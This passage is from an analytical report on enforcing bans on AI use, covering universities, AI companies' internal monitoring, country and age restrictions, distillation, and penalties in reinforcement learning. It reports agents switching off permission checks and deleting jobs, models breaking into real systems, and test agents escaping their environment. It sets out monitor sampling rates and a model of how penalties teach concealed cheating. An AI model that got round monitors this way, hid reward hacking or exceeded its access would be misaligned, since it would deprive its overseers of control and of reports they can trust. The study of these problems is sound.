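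Universities can make coursework count for less, which lowers *b*, the benefit of using AI. With the starting numbers, our student complies once *b* falls from 10 to below 8. Brian Conrad, a mathematics professor on Stanford's academic integrity working group, thinks it "very unfortunate" that grades will have to rely far more on timed exams. Lecturers can also question students about their essays. That raises *dK*, and also *c*, because a student who hides AI use must now learn the essay well enough to defend it. But 15 minutes each for 200 students takes 50 hours of a lecturer's time, and an oral exam can penalise students who stammer, panic or are still learning the language. Requiring drafting records raises *c* in the same way, but honest students have to keep them too.

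The return to in-person exams is harder on students with disabilities than on their classmates. Stanford University has allowed supervised exams across the university since September 2026 and wants high-stakes work done in person. It runs a separate testing centre for students with approved adjustments, such as extra time, but students without a formal diagnosis don't get that help. Students who wear prescription smart glasses must bring an ordinary pair.

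Take-home exams also let students with jobs or children choose their hours. Webcam supervision would keep that advantage, but Stanford strongly discourages it, and Tatum says students get round it with a second computer or a television screen. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research linking remote supervision to stress, loss of privacy and possibly worse performance. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that in a survey of 806 Princeton students, half of those who answered still wanted supervised exams, while 45% were opposed.

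## What does this imply for AI companies' own rules on how staff use models?

An AI company can log every question its staff ask its own chatbot, so it can check some of its rules almost perfectly, whereas a university cannot see what a student types into a chatbot at home. But the company cannot tell whether an engineer really read the code she approved, just as a lecturer cannot tell who thought of an essay's argument.

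### Anthropic's rule for job applicants

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, required job applicants to agree not to use an AI assistant to help write their applications. The rule applied to both marketing and engineering jobs, according to 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*, and was as hard to check as a lecturer's ban on AI. Fortune (2025) reported that February that the company encouraged employees to use AI but wanted to see how candidates communicated without it. In July Anthropic began allowing applicants to use AI on their cover letters and applications, though Fortune noted that other restrictions remained.

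Anthropic's ban on job applicants using chatbots was a weak deterrent, because the worst the company could do was reject them. An applicant who expected to be rejected without a chatbot's help had nothing to lose by using one. The weakest writers therefore had the most reason to break the rule, and applicants who obeyed it had to compete with text polished by a chatbot. Anthropic later dropped the ban, but that does not prove it failed, because nobody appears to have published a count of the breaches.

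### Who runs which model

Companies enforce rules about who may use a model mostly through access controls. Anthropic keeps one model, which it calls Model 2, for internal use only, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report. Two people must approve any access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the same report on the security blog rud.is. Employees without permission can't quietly ignore access controls, so deterrence hardly matters for these rules.

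For staff who do have permission, companies rely on logs. OpenAI runs software over the full conversations between its staff and their coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own). Human reviewers see only the interactions that look like possible problems. The software does not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in bespoke or local setups, according to IT Brief UK.

Anthropic's monitors cover more kinds of traffic, but for most kinds they check only a sample. The table gives four of the sampling rates that rud.is lists, as of mid-July 2026. The last column assumes that each request has the same, independent chance of being checked.

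| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of at least one check in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning by models in common agent software | All | 100% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Other traffic in which a model uses tools | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 2% |

Someone who made a single request of the third kind would have a 0.2% chance of being checked, while someone who made 1,000 would have an 86% chance of at least one check. Even then, a person may never read the checked request, because a second filter leaves only about 50 records a week for people to read. And because the monitors are designed to detect misbehaviour by models, a member of staff who broke a rule about her own work would probably not trigger them.

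The August report describes a case involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

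Nothing in rud.is's account suggests that the employee was hiding anything. But a company knows just as little when an employee hides her AI use on purpose. Secret use is therefore probably more harmful to an AI company, which may miss a warning about a model it is about to release, than to a university, which may award the wrong mark.

Raw records can make up for a failed check because a company can review them later. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the traffic of about 50,000 outside contractors who gave feedback on the models. The Next Web reported the number of chats in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic later ran a new filter over the transcripts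 it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

Records help only if someone checks them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a disclosure by OpenAI prompted the search. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would have noticed the incidents otherwise. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a letter asking whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no others. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, and is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

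### Data in outside tools

A company can only partly check whether staff follow a rule against pasting its data, such as unreleased test results, into another firm's chatbot, because they can still use their own phones.

In the workplace surveys, many people ignored bans of this kind, but some of them may have had no good permitted tool. Staff at a leading AI company can use one of the best models in the world at work. If an outside chatbot is worth only 2 more to an employee than the permitted one, *b* in the payoff model is 2. That is less than the starting moral cost of 3, so she obeys even if nobody checks.

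Heavy logging could undo this. An employee who doesn't want a monitor to see her half-formed ideas may prefer a tool her employer cannot search. The company then loses control of the data she enters and has no record of what she did with it.

### Approving work without reading it

Rules that require a person to read what an AI has written are the hardest to check. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A company can record who approved each change and when, but not whether that person read it. Suppose an engineer receives 40 changes a day and needs 15 minutes to read each one properly. That is ten hours' work, so she must either hold up her colleagues or approve changes she has not read.

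Most engineers at an AI company, unlike students, have no need to be ashamed of using AI, though some may be ashamed of only skimming its output. They are more likely to hide that they didn't check the output than that they used AI.

One episode at Anthropic comes close to this. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some of them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of those flags, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. Careful reviewers could have made the same mistakes, so the episode does not prove that anyone skimmed.

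A company could test its reviewers as ICML's organisers did, by planting something in what they review. If it slipped 40 known faults into AI-written code and engineers approved 12 of them, the miss rate would be 30%, give or take 14 points. But an engineer could pass the test by asking a second model to check the code, without reading any of it. That is a serious problem if the company wants its staff to understand what its models are building, though it may not matter if the company only wants code that works.

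Automated checks can also do part of the job. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed monitoring of proposed code changes, and the company now runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. These checks may find faults a tired engineer misses, but they also give her a reason to think she doesn't need to look for them herself.

### How staff differ from students

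AI companies have far fewer people to watch than universities do, and colleagues know one another's work. Small numbers also make hidden use harder to measure, because a list experiment needs hundreds of people and members of a safety team of 20 cannot be very confident that a survey is anonymous.

Many staff also care about the purpose of the rules. Anthropic says many of its employees signed a letter in 2026 calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of AI development. People like that probably have a high moral cost *m* for breaking a safety rule. But someone who believes the world is safer if her company stays ahead may decide that a shortcut harms nobody, and the honesty oath described earlier did little to stop lies that seemed harmless.

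Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Employees who know this have a reason to avoid causing another pause.

Staff are also better placed than students to avoid detection. Anthropic's monitoring can be switched off in simple ways, according to rud.is, and the company left the details out of the public version of its report. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The people who built the system presumably know it at least as well as that researcher does.

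### A ban on AI in safety reports

A company could have a good reason to require its staff to write safety reports without AI. Anthropic's list of ways in which a misaligned model could do serious harm includes undermining safety research, and it is a bad idea to rely on a model's judgement in a report on that model's dangers.

Suppose an employee believes in the rule, and her moral objection to breaking it counts as 12. The other numbers are the same as at the start. In an ordinary week, hiding AI use is worth 10 − 12 − 2 − 4 = −8 to her and obeying is worth −1, so she obeys. The night before a launch, the help is worth 20 instead of 10. Hiding is now worth 2, so she breaks the rule. The reports people write in the greatest hurry would then be the most likely to contain hidden AI work.

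Drafting the report on the company's own model would leave a log, so the employee uses a chatbot on her phone instead, which sends confidential test results outside the company. An AI-text detector would miss the most serious breach, in which she asks a chatbot what the results mean and writes up its answer herself.

The alternative is a disclosure rule, with a second person checking any report whose author declares AI help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a serious error gets through in 2% of reports written without AI, 4% of those with declared AI help and 10% of those with hidden help. If a ban stops a share *q* of the people who would otherwise use AI, and the rest hide it, the error rate in their reports is

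0.02*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*).

The table shows how large *q* must be for the ban to do better than the disclosure rule, assuming that people who don't declare their AI use are hiding it.

| Share of AI users who declare it under a disclosure rule | Error rate in their reports | Share of AI users a ban must stop to do better |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | More than 75% |
| Half | 7% | More than 38% |
| One in ten | 9.4% | More than 8% |

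Scientific authors hardly ever declare their AI use, which puts them below even the bottom row, where a modestly effective ban wins. Unlike a journal, an AI company can compare what its staff declare with its own logs. If staff have no reason to switch to their phones, this would expose most false declarations, and the company could get much closer to the top row. It can also use AI openly in the report itself. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, which raised one of the same objections as thezvi.

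### Laws on internal use

Governments have begun to regulate how companies use models internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they govern internal use. They must also maintain channels for whistleblowers and policies against retaliation, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose (Mayer Brown, 2025).

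Large developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). These incidents include a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (Goodwin, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

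A state can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it can't check for incidents the company never noticed. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't log an agent's activity may never have anything to report about it. Because better logging therefore brings more legal duties, companies may be tempted to avoid it, which is a good reason for their frameworks to require it.

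Companies also write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Outside review would help, and Anthropic has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers, to request it for the company's risk reports. The trust did not request a review of the August report.

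Whistleblower protection works best for breaches that many people know about. Roughly one in a hundred Princeton seniors who knew of an honour code violation had reported one. If 50 employees knew that their company was skipping a test it had promised to run, and each was as likely to speak up as those students, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. Protection from retaliation should raise that chance. But if one engineer secretly writes a safety report with a chatbot, nobody else knows about it to report it, so legal protection makes no difference.

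### An agreed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains why. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

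Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which simple AI detectors use on essays but which here measures how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better have lower perplexity and tend to be more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the suggestion a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Constantin says the proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or a penalty for breaking it. As it stands, companies would face a ban that could not be verified. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. The same rivalry would tempt companies to cheat on shared rules, because a company would gain most by secretly pressing ahead while the others held back.

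Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks to using it as a limit. It scores a model after pretraining, when the model has learned only to predict text, and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan argues that the measure therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

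That last effect would be displacement, and Ivanov estimates its size in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

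Companies might also hide a breach. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. It could test the model on text unlike anything in its training, which would worsen its score, or submit the score of an earlier version. Outsiders could rule this out only by running the test themselves on every model the company trains, including those it never releases, like Anthropic's Model 2.

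## What does it imply for limits on who may use released AI systems, and for what?

AI companies can lock their own staff out of a model, but limits on customers are harder to enforce because the companies often don't know who their customers are. Providers refuse service in some countries, set age limits, and forbid certain purposes, including training a rival model on their system's answers. Governments add their own limits. Unlike a lecturer, who sees the essay but not the chatbot conversation behind it, a provider sees the conversation and can refuse service without having to convince a misconduct panel. But it often cannot tell who is typing or what happens to the answer.

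### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to them. Because the block was sudden and limited to one country, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared how Italians' work changed from the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT to the four after with the change in the other countries. Overall output did not change significantly, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4% in the share of users who produced something on a given day. Italians did close about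 a third fewer "issues", which are reported problems in a project. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and then the gain shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these users down.

An earlier version of the work, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. The 2024 paper supersedes that figure, which came from a smaller sample and counted only software releases. About 2% of users made a release on any given day. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%.

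These studies measured output, which is a poor guide to how many people stopped using ChatGPT. A programmer whose output held steady might have got around the block, switched to GitHub's own AI tool (which the block did not affect), or managed well without either.

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for evidence of evasion in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location. On the first working day, Italian searches were 52 points higher on Google's relative scale than the pattern in other EU countries predicted, but the difference faded over the next three days. Use of one kind of connection to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher for the whole week.

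The payoff model predicts the brief jump in searches if most of the effort of hiding comes with the first use, since people who have found a workaround stop looking for one. But people who gave up would stop looking too. The lasting rise in Tor use suggests that at least some people succeeded, although it covers all Italian internet users, not only those who wanted ChatGPT. The changes among newer programmers suggest that some did lose access for a few days, because nothing would have changed if everyone had got round the block immediately. Many firms also prohibit VPNs on work devices, so the block may have worked better in offices than at home.

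### Countries without legal access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China also restricts it. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using it. They trained software to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished and ran it on preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. By August 2023 it flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. The first major Chinese rival opened to the general public only at the end of that month.

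Chinese scientists may have needed more help with English, so the restrictions could have reduced their AI use and still left it higher than elsewhere. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the restricted countries over the whole period to March 2024, and they found no evidence that the restrictions had reduced it.

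That conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow. The cleanest comparison covers the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major rival, and it shows no significant difference. But hardly anyone was using ChatGPT for abstracts yet. The study's figures imply that the software flagged about 3% of biology and medicine preprints in those weeks, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed. Restrictions could have halved such a small amount of use without producing a detectable difference. The longer comparison captures more use, but it also includes months when Chinese scientists had legal alternatives. The study does establish that the restrictions left a great deal of use in place, among people with unusually strong reasons to get round them.

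They could do so because others began selling access soon after the launch. Bao and colleagues describe people buying approved accounts and foreign phone numbers online, and intermediaries who pass on users' requests. As with essay mills, supply moved to sellers the rule did not reach.

When someone buys access through a reseller, OpenAI still receives every question, but the account may belong to the reseller, who may be passing on requests from many people. OpenAI does catch some of this use. In July 2024 it tightened its blocks after repeatedly detecting traffic from China. Someone who connects directly from a forbidden country is easy to spot, but someone who pays an intermediary can look like an ordinary customer elsewhere. However, the buyer has to find the money and trust a stranger with their questions. Research on digital piracy, which Bao and colleagues cite, suggests that such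 obstacles can put off casual users even when they don't stop professionals.

### Age limits

The best recent measurements of an age limit's effects come from British pornography sites. Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required all of these sites to use effective age checks, such as estimating a visitor's age from their face or examining an identity document. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, finds that traffic fell sharply at many sites with checks and rose at some without them.

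The fall in British traffic overstates how many people stopped, because a visitor who uses a VPN can appear to be abroad. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million when the rules began and fell to 900,000 by November, according to BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a study for the British government. That is still about a fifth more than before the rules, and it is unclear how many of these users were children.

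Ofcom also tracked what children did online instead of asking them. For *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026), it had tracking software installed on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Almost nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which Ofcom takes as a sign that many children were moving quickly between sites to find one that would let them in. The averages in the last column of this table, calculated from Ofcom's totals, complicate that reading.

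| Where the age check appears | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any content | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
| After blurred images | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
| After clear images that are not pornographic | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |
| No check | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min | 21 seconds |

Children left sites with no check about as quickly as sites that blocked them on entry, so a short visit is weak evidence that a check turned a child away.

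Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, conducted before Pornhub, the best-known site, introduced checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. In the earlier study, one 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. After the checks began, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one that had no check. Five children are too few to generalise from, but his case shows how a check can work on one site while the activity moves to others. The study may also have missed some of the children who evaded the checks, because its tracker switches off when an iPhone user turns on a personal VPN.

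Ofcom says that circumvention "appears low", but in BMG Research's survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, 39% said they had got round an age check, and 53% had picked a site or app because it had no check or an easy one. These findings are mostly consistent, because the survey counted every kind of check, and the most common method was to enter a false date of birth. About a quarter of all the children surveyed had posed as someone older, and 11% of that quarter had used a parent's or relative's identity document. By children's own account, stricter checks seem to work much better than those that only ask users to state their age.

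Evidence about AI chatbots is much thinner. Koh (2026) reports in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 19 August 2026 and automatically gives a teen account to registered users whom its system judges to be under 18. An adult whom the system misjudges gets a more heavily filtered chatbot, which is much less harmful than a mark of zero, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence than a university should.

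A company that guesses age from behaviour has to let a child use the service for a while before it has anything to judge by, and better software will not change that. For that reason, Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules out the method for enforcing the minimum age of 16 that the British government plans for social media in 2027.

A New York law requires chatbots to verify users' ages and limits the features open to under-18s, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). In September the European Commission proposed its KIDS Act, which would put duties on AI chatbots and companions as well as social media. The New York law is too new for its effects to have been measured, and the European one is only a proposal. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*,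 written for an American think tank, predicts that age verification and blanket bans will fail for chatbots as they did for social media. The British figures support only part of this prediction.

Parents may not be able to fill the gap. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a French survey in which 40% of children aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Some of those children may be hiding their use, and some parents may never have asked.

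### Forbidden purposes

Providers also forbid uses such as fraud, which may not be evident from the request alone. Someone who asks for a convincing imitation of a bank's email might be committing fraud or training staff to recognise it, and the provider has to guess which, even with a complete record of the request.

As with AI detectors, most flags will be wrong if breaches are rare enough. If 100 of a million users want help with a crime, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 will flag 90 criminals and about 1,000 innocent people. Refusing to answer flagged users, or asking them for more information, is tolerable with that many errors, but reporting them all to the police would not be.

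The 2026 dispute over distillation involves a purpose that providers can hardly see. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a strong model's answers. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Distillation itself is not illegal. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

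The projects it describes show how little evidence a provider may have. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. If 50 accounts had asked those 5,000 questions, each would have asked 100, which is not unusual. The training happened later on other people's computers, where OpenAI has no logs. A company collecting millions of answers would be easier to notice because of the volume, unless it spread the requests over enough resold accounts.

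Researchers on most of these projects described them in public papers and named the American models they had used, which is closer to carrying on openly than to concealment. In the payoff model, they had little reason to hide. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, though they do not tell companies to distil American models, so neither conscience nor the opinion of colleagues is likely to deter them much. When American officials raised the matter in July, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

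OpenAI's remaining sanction is to cut off the account, which does little once the user has the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. Sources disagree about how much American providers have lost this way. One American official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

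### Models that anyone can download

Someone refused by a provider can download an open model and run it on her own machine, where nobody logs her questions or can cut her off. Downloading one is not suspicious in itself, since prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). Distillation can make this option more attractive, because skills taken from a restricted model may end up in one that anybody can download.

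None of the studies above counted how many people moved to such models after a provider turned them away, but we can still work out when a restriction would reduce harm. Suppose that without the restriction, the provider would see and stop a share *v* of harmful uses. Suppose that with it, a share *s* of the harmful users give up and the rest move to where the provider sees nothing. The restriction prevents more harm only if *s* is greater than *v*. For example, if the provider would have stopped 30 in 100 harmful uses, the restriction reduces harm if it makes 50 in 100 harmful users give up, but increases harm if only 20 do.

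This treats every user as equally harmful, which is often wrong. For example, a service might have 950 casual users and 50 determined ones, each of whom does 19 times as much harm as a casual user, so the two groups do equal harm in total. A restriction that stops every casual user but no determined one would cut the number of users by 95% but the harm by only half. If the provider could have stopped 60% of the harm by monitoring use, it would have done better to leave the service open.

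Age limits differ because they are meant to protect casual users. If a nine-year-old gives up at the first check, the limit has protected that child, even if a determined boy of 14 tries 25 sites. An age check on AI companions could therefore do a lot of good even if it is easy to evade. For a rule against helping with serious crimes, the few determined users matter most, and they have the most reason to switch to a model that keeps no logs.

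Providers can avoid part of this trade-off by restricting a user's access instead of refusing it. A teenager with a filtered ChatGPT account still has a reason to stay, and OpenAI can still notice if she is in trouble. If OpenAI refused her an account, she might go to a companion app that never asks her age.

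## Does penalising an AI system's misconduct teach it to hide?

A company can also apply a ban to the AI system itself. The company may not know who its customers are or what they do with an answer, but it controls the training that shapes the model's behaviour. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the company adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well.

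A model can score well without doing what its developer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes some tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Developers can forbid this by running a monitor, often another model, that looks for signs of cheating, and by withholding the reward when it finds them. But if flags then become rarer, the developer, like the lecturer, can't tell from that alone whether the model has stopped cheating or the monitor has stopped detecting it.

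### Four choices on a task that may be impossible

In November 2026 Michael Hochberg, of an institute for evolutionary science in Montpellier, published a model of what happens after such a penalty. He treats the penalty as a form of selection, like an antibiotic that kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to spread.

On each task, the system in his model can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way the monitor catches less often, or report that the task cannot be solved. Some tasks have no honest solution, and the system can't always tell which. Let *w* be its estimate of the chance that a task is unsolvable. Completing a task earns 1. The model subtracts *e* for the effort of honest work on a solvable task, *k* for any cheating, and a further *c* for concealing it. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *dO* and concealed cheating with probability *dK*. If the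 developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches cheating, the four choices earn the following.

| Choice | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Work honestly | (1 − *w*) × (1 − *e*) |
| Cheat openly | 1 − *dO* − *k* |
| Cheat and conceal it | 1 − *dK* − *c* − *k* |
| Report that the task cannot be solved | 0 |

Training makes the best-paid choice more common. As with the student and her chatbot, concealment beats openness when *dO* − *dK* is greater than *c*. The new element is *w*, because honest work may fail. Concealed cheating beats honest work when

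*w* > 1 − (1 − *dK* − *c* − *k*) / (1 − *e*).

If the costs are small enough to ignore, this becomes *w* > *dK*. The system then cheats secretly whenever honest work is more likely to fail than secret cheating is to be caught.

### A worked case

Hochberg illustrates the model with invented numbers. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. The model subtracts 0.05 for honest effort, 0.01 for cheating and a further 0.02 for concealing it. Before the penalty, the net reward is 0.99 for open cheating and at most 0.95 for honest work, so training pushes the system towards open cheating on every task. The penalty cuts the net reward for open cheating to 1 − 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.09, but that for concealed cheating only to 1 − 0.1 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.87.

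| Estimated chance that the task is unsolvable | Honest work | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Honest work |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Honest work |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Conceal |
| 100% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Conceal |

The system switches from honest work to secret cheating once it puts the chance that a task is unsolvable above about 8%. Suppose that 30% of tasks are unsolvable and the system always knows which. It ends up cheating secretly on those and working honestly on the rest. The share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, but only part of that drop is a real improvement. The system still cheats on the unsolvable tasks, though without the penalty it would have ended up cheating openly on the solvable ones too. A system that could not tell the two kinds of task apart would put the chance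 at 30% every time, which is above the threshold, and would end up cheating secretly on all of them.

Losing the reward removes concealed cheating from the unsolvable tasks only if the monitor catches more than 97% of it. The developer could instead add a fine, which in this example would have to be 8.7 times the reward if the monitor never flagged honest work, and 17.4 times if it wrongly flagged 5% of honest work. As with people, no fine is large enough if the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work.

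Hidden cheating is rare at first, so a penalty can seem to work for some time before it fails. Hochberg proposes checking with a second monitor that is not used in training. If that monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating, it will flag 18% of attempts in the example, while the first flags 3%. An audit of about 50 attempts would reveal the difference four times out of five. The check fails if the second monitor misses the same cheating as the first.

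### Removing the reward, or paying for honest failure

One remedy is to fix the test so that cheating gets no reward, caught or not. In the example, open cheating would then yield −0.01 and concealed cheating −0.03, both worse than giving up, so the system would gain nothing by hiding, whatever its estimate of the task. But developers repair the flaws their monitors reveal. Cheating that uses flaws no monitor has found is still rewarded, so repairs can also favour the cheating that is hardest to see.

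The other remedy keeps the penalty and rewards the system for reporting that a task cannot be solved. This reward must be greater than what the system can expect from concealed cheating, so in the example it must exceed 0.87, nearly as much as the reward for success. With a reward that high, a system might call solvable tasks impossible, so the developer checks some of the reports and gives no reward for false ones. The table shows what the system does if an honest report earns as much as a solved task.

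| Share of reports checked | Works honestly when the chance that the task is unsolvable is | Conceals cheating when it is | Reports when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 5% | never | above 5% |
| 14% | below 8% | never | above 8% |
| 20% | below 8% | 8% to 35% | above 35% |
| 100% | below 8% | 8% to 87% | above 87% |

Checking more reports brings concealment back. A system that is unsure about a task risks getting no reward if it reports, while hidden cheating brings the same reward whether or not the task has a solution. At a checking rate of 14%, concealment disappears, but the system then gives up on every task it is not confident about, including some it could have solved. The developer would also struggle to find the right rate, because it depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating.

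The timing of the payment and the penalty also matters. Hochberg simulated small neural networks that always knew which tasks were unsolvable. When he introduced the payment and the penalty together, 50 of 100 networks were still cheating secretly at the end. When he introduced the payment first, 98 of 100 learned to report. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training teaches a model to make claims it cannot support, also offers a training schedule that avoids the problem, though its experiments used only small models.

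In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on 898 hacking tasks when some of them broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. That fits the prediction that misconduct is concentrated in tasks a system cannot solve, but, as Hochberg acknowledges, it does not establish that penalties had taught the agents to hide anything. OpenAI's graders will now also give credit to a model that correctly says a task is broken, asks what the task means or stops without doing damage. The company leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt, because it fears that penalties would select for concealment.

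### What happened in experiments

Experiments have found that models penalised for visible signs of cheating can keep cheating while showing fewer signs. None measured the costs and detection rates in Hochberg's formulas, so neither the 8% threshold nor any like it has been tested in a real language model.

Penalties can also reduce misconduct. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs that rewarded coding models for passing one visible test and cut the reward when a probe, software that reads a model's internal activity, detected signs of deception. He measured how much better each model did on the visible test than on the full set. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty, 46 of the 86 with the weakest penalty and 13 of the 90 with the strongest. A developer who relied on the probe would still have been misled quite often, because 33 of the 67 runs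 that scored low for deception on two different readings had a gap of more than 10 points.

### Training models to confess

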